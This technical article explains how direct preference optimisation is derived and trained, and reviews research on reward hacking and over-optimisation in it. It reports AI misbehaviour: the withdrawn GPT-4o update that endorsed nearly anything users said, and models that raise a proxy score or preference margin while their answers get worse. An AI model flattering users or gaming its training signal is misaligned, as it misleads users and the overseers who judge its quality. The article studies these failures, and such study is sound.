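# Reward hacking in direct preference optimisation, and whether limits on learning rate, epochs and weight decay contain it

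## What is direct preference optimisation, and what do its training settings control?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a more direct way to do what developers had until then done with reinforcement learning. It needs no separate reward model, and the model generates no text during training. The training program minimises a loss function of a few lines on a fixed dataset, much as it would for any classifier. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, people took until about the autumn of 2023 to find the data and settings that made DPO work. Open models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 still use it, though Lambert regards it as a way to get a solid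 model rather than the best one.

The settings matter because the DPO loss may keep falling while the model's answers stop improving or get worse. Rafailov and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether a slight drop in one of their own performance curves was an example of this. The usual precautions are a low learning rate, few passes through the data and some weight decay. Whether they can help depends on what each one acts on, which becomes clear only from how the loss is derived.

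### Learning from human feedback in two stages

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a model that has already been trained to imitate good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. That model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and human labellers pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly.

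Fitting scores to choices requires an assumption about how one turns into the other. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing. For that reason, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) points out, preference data can teach only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt.

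The second stage has a penalty built into it:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that usually comes straight from supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers that π produces, of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

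The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each 50% while the trained model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 (with natural logarithms, as everywhere below). The coefficient β sets how strongly the trained model is penalised for diverging from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

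### From the reward to the DPO loss

A language model produces text in discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so developers cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the model's weights. Hence the reinforcement learning. DPO avoids it by solving the penalised objective on paper first. Write the KL term as an average log-ratio, divide everything by β and flip the sign, and the task becomes

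minimise: average of log[ π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

This would be another KL divergence, between π and the expression underneath it, if that expression summed to one over all answers. It doesn't, but dividing it by its own sum mends the problem:

Z(x) = sum over all answers y of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

This normalising constant depends on the prompt, the reference and the reward, but not on π, so bringing it in shifts the objective by an amount that training cannot change. What is left is a true KL divergence. By Gibbs' inequality a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best possible model, call it q, is

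q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two answers start at 50% each and have rewards of 1 and 0, the higher-reward answer rises to 73% with a β of 1 and to 99.995% with a β of 0.1.

Nobody can compute q directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of exactly 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead turned the formula round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

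r(x, y) = β log[q(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same number in both. It cancels. Writing y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log[q(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[q(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

Passing this difference through σ gives the probability of the labeller's choice in terms of language models alone. The last step is to put the trainable model π in place of the unknown q and fit it as one would fit a reward model, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of the choices that labellers actually made. For one pair, the DPO loss is

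L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

and the training objective is its average over the dataset.

In principle, the rewriting loses nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference gives every answer some probability, every reward function has an equivalent of the form β log(π/π₀) that differs by an amount that depends only on the prompt. But the proof concerns what an ideal model could represent, and does not cover what a real network reaches after a limited number of steps on a limited set of pairs.

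The quantity β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] is the implicit reward of an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that DPO still involves reward modelling, because the ratio to the reference model serves as the reward model. In RLHF, the reward model exists before the second stage begins, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that DPO's implicit reward exists only after training. The same paper shows that the trained model, good or bad, is always the KL-penalised optimum of its own implicit reward. A high implicit reward is therefore not independent evidence that an answer is good.

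### One pair, worked through

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, uses a compact notation that makes the loss easier to handle. Let the margin Δ be the growth, since the reference model, of the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected answer:

Δ = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)] − [log π₀(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x)]

The loss for the pair is then −log σ(βΔ), and βΔ is the implicit-reward margin. The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, so values in the minus tens are ordinary. Here is an invented pair in which the reference slightly favours the wrong answer:

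| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −42 | −40 |
| Log-probability, model in training | −40 | −46 |
| Log-ratio | +2 | −6 |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.6 |

The margin Δ is 2 − (−6) = 8, so βΔ = 0.8. The logistic function converts this to a probability of 0.69 for the labeller's choice, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. Before the first training step, the model is identical to the reference, so Δ is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for every pair and any β.

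If training had instead brought the two log-probabilities to −45 and −51, the margin would still be 8 and the loss still 0.37, because the loss depends only on the margin. But the preferred answer would be about twenty times less probable than under the reference.

People also watch these numbers during a training run. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which describes a standard library for this kind of training, lists the average implicit reward of preferred and of rejected answers, the average gap between them (the "margin"), and the "accuracy", which is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. The margin already includes β, so it corresponds to 0.8 in the example rather than 8.

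### What happens in a training step

A gradient is a list with one entry for each weight in the network, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. For one pair it is

gradient of L = −β · σ(−βΔ) · [gradient of log π(y⁺|x) − gradient of log π(y⁻|x)]

Moving the weights against this gradient pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down. The factor σ(−βΔ) sets how strongly the pair changes the weights. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.31 in the worked example. It approaches 1 for a pair that the model ranks badly wrong and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method that raises one probability and lowers the other without this weighting, the model's summaries broke down into repetitions of the word "when".

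The training program does not take pairs singly. It averages the gradient over a batch, changes the weights a little, and goes on to the next batch. In the plainest version,

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

where η is the learning rate, the number that scales every step. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset: 64,000 pairs in batches of 64 make 1,000 steps, and a second epoch goes through the same pairs again. The learning rate usually varies over a run. A warm-up raises it from zero over the early steps, and a decay schedule lowers it afterwards, often along half a cosine wave (cosine annealing). Rafailov and colleagues' defaults were a batch of 64, a β of 0.1 and a learning rate that rose to 10⁻⁶, one millionth, over the first 150 steps; for summarisation they set β to 0.5. Current advice has hardly moved. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a practical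 guide, suggests starting with a β of 0.1 and a learning rate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, lower than for supervised fine-tuning.

Most training today uses something more elaborate than the plain update, namely an optimiser called AdamW, which comes from Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. For each weight it keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and another of their squares, v, and it moves the weight by η · m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient for some weight holds steady, m/√v is close to 1, and the weight moves by about η per step however large or small the gradient is. The learning rate then comes close to being a direct limit on the distance per step. (The original DPO experiments used RMSprop, an older optimiser that also scales each step by the recent size of the gradients.)

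The W in AdamW stands for weight decay, which shrinks every trained weight slightly towards zero at each step. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), the usual reasons for using it are to control the growth of the weights and to prevent overfitting. An older technique, L2 regularisation, has a similar effect and works by adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. The two are equivalent with plain gradient descent but not with an adaptive optimiser. There, the division by √v also applies to the penalty's gradient, so weights with a history of large gradients are shrunk much less. Loshchilov and Hutter therefore took the decay out of the gradient and applied it separately.

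In the neural network library PyTorch, each step of *AdamW* begins by subtracting η × λ × weight from each weight, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient, so cutting the learning rate also cuts the decay. Loshchilov and Hutter's version scaled the decay by the schedule only. PyTorch sets λ to 0.01 by default, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as typical for language models. Neither number comes from preference training. Loshchilov and Hutter ran their experiments on image classifiers, with training budgets of 100 to 1,800 epochs, and the default settings that Rafailov and colleagues list for DPO include no weight decay.

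Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. The common alternative is a LoRA adapter, introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and training changes only A and B. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 128,000, or 0.8% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model.

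Learning rates do not carry over between full fine-tuning and LoRA. With LoRA, the learning rate controls updates to A and B, not W, and a constant, α, multiplies their product. Hu and colleagues found that tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. A LoRA learning rate is therefore an incomplete description without its α and rank.

### Which settings belong to the loss

Of these settings, only β and the reference model appear in the DPO loss, and together with the preference data they determine where its minimum lies. The learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the number of epochs, AdamW and its weight decay all belong to the optimiser, and LoRA only restricts which weights the optimiser can change. Halving the learning rate, for example, leaves the loss function the same but changes the path the weights take and how far along it they are when training stops.

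This matters more because DPO does not enforce its KL penalty the way RLHF does. In RLHF, the model keeps writing new answers during training, the training program compares their probabilities with those under the reference model, and any drift immediately lowers the reward. DPO has no such check, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes its constraint as implicit, entering only through the reference model in the loss. β therefore describes how far the ideal solution lies from the reference, given enough data and training to convergence, but does not cap how far a particular run moves. Kruzhilov found pairs of runs with nearly identical loss curves but several-fold differences in KL divergence, partly because β also scales the gradient and so affects the step size.

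The optimiser's settings help β keep the model near its reference, though none of them depends on how good the answers are. Stopping after one epoch limits the number of steps, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality often declines before the first epoch ends. Weight decay is the least direct of these limits. In full fine-tuning it pulls all the weights towards zero, where the network would be nothing like the reference model. With LoRA it pulls only the adapter's weights towards zero, which would restore the model from which training began.

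## What does reward hacking mean when there is no separate reward model?

In RLHF, reward hacking means that the language model learns to write answers that score well with the reward model without being any better. OpenAI ran into this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it. The company withdrew the update, which had looked good on benchmarks, after three days. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert retells OpenAI's explanation that the training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward overpowered the others.

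DPO has no separate reward model whose score could be inflated. In their 2024 scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for DPO and similar methods, which they call direct alignment algorithms. The nearest equivalent to that score is the implicit reward, but it comes from the model being trained. Developers therefore have to decide which quantities to compare before they can tell whether DPO has gone wrong.

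### The usual definition

Most researchers compare the training objective with the assessments of an outside judge, which may be a person, a stronger language model or a reward model not used in the optimisation. The judge has to be outside because every DPO-trained model is optimal by its own implicit reward. The comparison shows over-optimisation when further training improves the objective while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. In DPO, improving the objective means lowering the loss, which widens the implicit-reward margin.

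Reward hacking is a narrower term than over-optimisation. It means scoring well on the training signal in ways its designers did not want, such as making every summary longer. Two curves are enough to show over-optimisation, but calling it hacking also requires knowing how the model widened the margin. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably. Papers also disagree on what counts as over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues include a plateau in quality, whereas *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reserves the term for cases where raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward.

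Sources also differ on what the proxy is in DPO. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the problem to the implicit reward, which departs from what people intended when KL divergence is high. According to the survey, the model concentrates its probability on a narrow set of "safe" answers that are not very useful. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat the finite dataset as the proxy. They argue that a few tens of thousands of comparisons stand in for human preferences much as a reward model does, and that training can over-optimise for them in the same way. The two views are largely compatible, because DPO learns the implicit reward from the dataset.

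### Is it just overfitting?

Overfitting differs from over-optimisation, at least in principle. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an overfitted model as one that has memorised its training examples, so its accuracy rises on them but falls on held-out examples of the same task. An over-optimised model improves on the proxy even for held-out examples, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of the intended goal. A DPO model is overfitting if its training loss falls while its validation loss (the same loss on pairs held out from training) rises. It is over-optimising if both losses fall but an outside judge likes its answers less.

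Even in RLHF, the distinction between over-optimisation and overfitting is not always clear. One of Lambert's examples of over-optimisation is a 2022 Anthropic experiment that split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. The researchers then trained a language model against the first reward model, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains stopped carrying over to the second. But the two reward models measured the same thing on different data, so by Lambert's definition this was overfitting.

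*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that DPO does not have RLHF's over-optimisation problem. A model trained with reinforcement learning can discover new answers that the reward model overrates, whereas DPO does not explore new answers. On this argument, what other researchers call over-optimisation in DPO is overfitting to the training pairs.

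The objection is right about the mechanism but doesn't settle the matter, because widening the margin on pairs in the dataset also changes the probability of answers outside it, which have no labels. (The same paper lists a bias towards such answers among DPO's weaknesses.) One could fairly call this a failure to generalise, but a model might do well on held-out pairs and still write worse answers, because those pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs and not from the trained model itself. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens, and those on DPO borrowed their design from earlier work on RLHF.

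### The hump in RLHF

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes with the amount of optimisation. Using people to judge quality would have taken far too many judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on these labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking its score with the gold model. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

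For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data. This β has nothing to do with the β in the DPO loss, and this α has nothing to do with the α that scales a LoRA adapter.

The gain peaks where the slope, α − β − β log d, is zero, which is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8, where d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20. It falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is a KL divergence of about 148 in this example. Whatever the constants, the gain returns to zero at e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the peak. The formula is an empirical fit, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

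Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different formula, d(α − βd), to best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same effect. They therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard two different methods have optimised. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without improving either score.

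Noise in the proxy alone cannot explain the downward half of the curve. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average on the proxy will then score 1 above average on the gold model, on average. Only half of the apparent gain is real, but more optimisation still never makes the answers worse. For quality to fall, the proxy has to have some other kind of error, such as overrating the kind of answer that heavy optimisation produces.

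Several other results from Gao and colleagues bear on DPO. Larger proxy reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. Training the proxy for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as much data helped substantially. The size of the language model hardly mattered. With the same proxy, the gold scores of models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same KL divergence. When they varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as early stopping would, though they caution that this may depend on their settings.

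Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data, but Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Raising K above about log M doesn't increase this ceiling and risks over-optimisation. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 11%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. Those experiments did not include DPO, but the proof of the ceiling covers any method that learns from the comparisons, with or without a reward model. The proof assumes an idealised world where answers have independent, normally distributed rewards. In that world, the limit comes from the data, so leaving out the reward model does not remove it.

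### The hump in DPO

Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same curve in DPO. They trained Pythia models, a family of open research models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a dataset of 92,000 pairs of summaries. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each size with seven values of β and three loss functions, for a total of 63 combinations. A low β is a loose constraint, so the seven values served as seven KL budgets.

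The other two losses, IPO (identity preference optimisation) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), are functions of the same implicit-reward margin βΔ as DPO's:

| Loss | Formula, with z = βΔ | At z = 0 | At z = 1 | At z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss keeps falling however wide the margin gets. SLiC's loss reaches zero at a margin of 1 and stays there, and IPO's loss rises again if the margin exceeds its target.

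Each run lasted one epoch, with a learning rate of 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 128. These settings were cautious by the usual standard, at half the learning rate and twice the batch size of the original DPO defaults. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated each model at four evenly spaced checkpoints during training and again at the end. For 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's summary with the one in the dataset, in shuffled order to offset any position bias. They used the model's win rate, the share of these comparisons it won, in place of Gao's gold score.

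Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked surprisingly early, after about 25% of the epoch, and then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The smaller models showed a similar pattern. A quarter of the epoch is only about 180 steps, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. With so few checkpoints, the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later, but it clearly came well before the end of the epoch.

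The decline began during the first epoch, before the model had seen any pair twice. This also rules out the simplest overfitting explanation, that the model memorised pairs through repetition.

Model size made a large difference. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference model than the larger ones, reached lower win rates and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the size of the language model barely mattered. The results probably differ because they held the reward model fixed while changing the language model. In DPO, one network serves as both, so a smaller language model is also a smaller reward model, and small reward models did badly in Gao's experiments.

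IPO was the most stable of the three losses. It ended at lower KL divergences for the same β, as its designers had predicted, and showed little or no over-optimisation with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly to each other.

Gao's formula fitted the results well when the win rate replaced the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's formula. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but do not establish that the logarithmic formula is the right one. They also do not show that the fitted constants would apply to reward scores, because a win rate cannot exceed 100% and a reward score has no such limit. Tang and colleagues caution against comparing the two kinds of curve directly.

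### Loss and accuracy are poor guides to quality

The hump relates quality to KL divergence, but as Gao and colleagues pointed out, divergence can grow without any gain on the training signal. Showing over-optimisation in the full sense requires measuring the training signal too. Rafailov and colleagues therefore compared win rates with the loss and the implicit-reward accuracy, which developers routinely watch.

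Neither accuracy nor loss predicted the win rate well. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models were better at both, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

Losses from runs with different values of β are hard to compare, which is one reason for caution. A margin Δ of 8 gives a loss of 0.37 at a β of 0.1 but 0.65 at a β of 0.01, so pooling the runs could hide a relationship that exists within each one. Accuracy avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the margin is positive, but it predicted the win rate no better than loss did.

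Rafailov and colleagues computed their evaluation figures, including loss and accuracy, on the 256 held-out posts. Accuracy did not rise or fall with quality. If ordinary overfitting had caused the fall in quality, accuracy should have fallen too. They attribute the mismatch to the loss function, which many models can minimise equally well, including some that favour answers found nowhere in the data.

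Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result by comparing offline training, which uses a fixed dataset as DPO normally does, with online training, in which the model keeps writing new answers for a preference model to rank. Both used the IPO loss. The offline models were better at telling which of two answers was preferred, but worse at writing answers. Across the experiments, how well a model identified the preferred answer had little correlation with how well it wrote answers.

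Critics of the term "reward hacking" are partly right. When DPO goes wrong, the model fails to generalise from the pairs in the dataset to the answers it writes itself, and this can be called overfitting. But the usual remedy for overfitting is to stop training when the loss on held-out data rises, and these results give no reason to expect that loss to rise when the answers start to get worse, so someone has to generate answers from the model and judge them.

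### How far the evidence reaches

The hump is well established. Tang and colleagues found it on four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, with both online and offline training. Online training reached a higher peak on all four. These runs used IPO, which qualifies the good result for that loss in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. IPO may delay over-optimisation, but it does not prevent it. In a smaller follow-up, Rafailov and colleagues saw the same trends for DPO and SLiC with Google's Gemma 2 2B on a conversation dataset.

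In the closest replication for small models, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on the Reddit task for two epochs, with three random seeds. With a loose KL constraint (β = 0.01), DPO's win rate peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined as the KL divergence grew.

In the Rafailov experiments, people chose the preferred summaries and GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline could have come from differences between human and GPT-4 preferences. Nguyen and colleagues ruled out this explanation by using one gold reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the trained models. Quality still fell.

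The main experiments of Rafailov and colleagues also cover only one task, with short outputs, and use models that were small even by 2024 standards. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points, so a small dip between two checkpoints is weak evidence, and the case depends on the same curve shape appearing in many runs. The judge was a language model, which has its own biases.

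The experiments' largest gap on training limits is that they varied only β to change the strength of the optimisation. Every run used the same learning rate, and none tested weight decay. The checkpoints show what stopping earlier would have achieved, but not whether a model that moves away from the reference more slowly would write better answers at the same distance from it, or would only take longer to reach the same peak and decline. Gao's result for the KL penalty suggests the second possibility, but it comes from reinforcement learning against a separate reward model.

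## Why can the loss keep falling while the answers get worse?

The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the margin Δ, so it does not directly limit how the probabilities of the model's other possible answers change. The loss can therefore fall whether the model's answers get better or worse.

### Good and bad models with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and the dataset holds one comparison, in which a labeller preferred the first to the second. Here are two models that training might produce:

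| | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | Loss at β = 0.1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.79208 | 0.00792 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.49 | 1.55 |

Both models make the preferred answer 100 times as probable as the rejected one. The reference model made them equally probable, so both models have a margin of log 100, or 4.6, and the same loss. Model A has moved probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, as intended. Model B gives the third answer 99% of the time, though no labeller compared it with another answer.

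RLHF would distinguish the two models, because model B would incur three times the KL penalty and the reward model would score the third answer as soon as the language model started generating it. In DPO, model B's implicit reward is +0.16 for the third answer and −0.37 for the preferred one, and nothing in the dataset contradicts that ranking.

Rafailov and colleagues generalise this point in their 2024 scaling study, using a matrix Q with a row for each labelled pair and a column for each possible combination of prompt and answer. Each row has +1 in the column of the preferred answer, −1 in that of the rejected answer and zeros elsewhere. If a vector v lists log(π/π₀) for every combination, then Qv lists the margins of all the pairs, and the loss depends on the model only through Qv. Adding to v any vector u for which Qu = 0 therefore leaves the loss unchanged. These vectors form the null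 space of Q, which is very large because there are far more possible answers than labelled pairs.

One such change, which is always possible, is to lower the log-probabilities of all the labelled answers to a prompt by the same amount. The differences between them stay the same, and the lost probability must go to answers outside the dataset. Model B differs from model A in exactly this way, with both labelled answers about 79 times less probable.

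To test whether training really ends up at such solutions, Rafailov and colleagues used a small recurrent network that makes three choices in a row, each among three actions. There are only 27 possible sequences, so they could track the probability of every one. They first trained the network to imitate three example sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC with a single preference between two of them. Under all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences in neither dataset, often to just a few of them. The trends were much the same at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs differed a good deal, which Rafailov and colleagues take as a sign that the loss has many solutions. They used a single preference to exaggerate the shortage of data, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is in language models.

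The loss allows model B but does not by itself lead to it. Suppose the three-answer model had a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each answer. Gradient descent would raise the preferred answer's logit, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount and leave the third alone. When the preferred answer became 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the probabilities would be about 0.943, 0.009 and 0.047, which is better than model A. But a language model uses the same weights to produce every answer, so a change meant for two answers also affects the others.

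### Margins without a limit

The 100:1 ratio in the example was an arbitrary place to stop. The loss would be 0.41 at 1,000:1 and 0.22 at 1,000,000:1, and it keeps falling as the ratio grows, so no finite ratio minimises it.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the Bradley-Terry model. If 80% of labellers prefer one answer and 20% the other, the average loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.8, which means that βΔ is log 4, or 1.39. The best margin Δ is then 13.9 at a β of 0.1 and 2.8 at a β of 0.5, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. If all the labellers agree, σ(βΔ) would have to equal 1, which requires an infinite margin. The model that minimises the loss then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, however large β is.

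A pair that only one person has labelled is always unanimous, so the dataset records a preference of 100% even if a fifth of people would have chosen the other answer. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, point out that preference datasets commonly have one label per pair, or at most a few, while the models have billions of weights. They prove that if no answer appears in more than one pair and the model can adjust each answer separately, the loss is at its lowest whenever every rejected answer has zero probability and every preferred answer has a probability above zero, however small. These optima include models that almost never write any answer from the dataset. In this setting, β affects how fast training approaches such a solution but cannot change where it ends up.

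Real datasets are less extreme than the case in the proof because many of their pairs are similar. Where labellers made conflicting choices on similar pairs, shared weights force a compromise with a finite margin. This helps less when the network can easily tell the pairs apart, and large networks can memorise a great deal.

RLHF has the same weakness in theory, since the Bradley-Terry model also requires infinite rewards in that case. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty can then balance those rewards. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

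They demonstrated the difference on a problem with three answers, a, b and c, and three comparisons: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The model was three logits, trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds per setting. DPO always ended up giving answer a with near certainty, at every strength of the KL term.

Their remedy, IPO, changes what the model maximises. In place of a reward that can grow without limit, it uses the probability of beating a randomly drawn answer, which cannot exceed 1. The ideal margin between two answers is then the difference in these probabilities divided by β. (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ for this coefficient.) In practice nobody knows the probabilities, so the loss uses the label itself, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and counts every pair in both orders:

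½[(Δ − 1/β)² + Δ²] = (Δ − 1/(2β))² + a constant

IPO's target margin is 1/(2β), or 5 at a β of 0.1. The loss in the earlier table, (βΔ − 1)², has its target at 1/β, which is twice as large for the same β. When two answers start at 50% each and one is always preferred, IPO's ideal model gives the preferred answer a probability of 51% at a β of 10, 62% at a β of 1 and 99.3% at a β of 0.1, while DPO's gives it 100% at all three values.

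A fixed target has its own problems. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by a log-probability gap of 8 and the target is 5, IPO reaches zero loss while the rejected answer is still about 20 times more probable than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this in general. Fisch and colleagues describe another problem, which arises when b beats a and c beats b in the data. Adding a comparison in which c beats a should increase confidence that c is best, but under IPO it shrinks the gap between c and a by a third.

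IPO also leaves the model under-determined. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note in an appendix that when the data never include one of three answers, any model with the right ratio between the other two minimises the loss. IPO would stop model B's ratio from growing past the target but would not penalise the 99% on the unseen answer. This fits the earlier win-rate results, in which IPO was steadier than DPO but still over-optimised on some tasks.

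### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

During DPO training, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers often fall together. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the preferred answers' probability likelihood displacement. It is benign if the lost probability moves to answers that are about as good, such as rewordings, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

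Earlier explanations blamed long answers, interference between training examples or the limited capacity of the model. To exclude these, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time with answers of a single token. Each prompt was a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with. They first fine-tuned the models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO, and averaged the largest fall over ten prompts:

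| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

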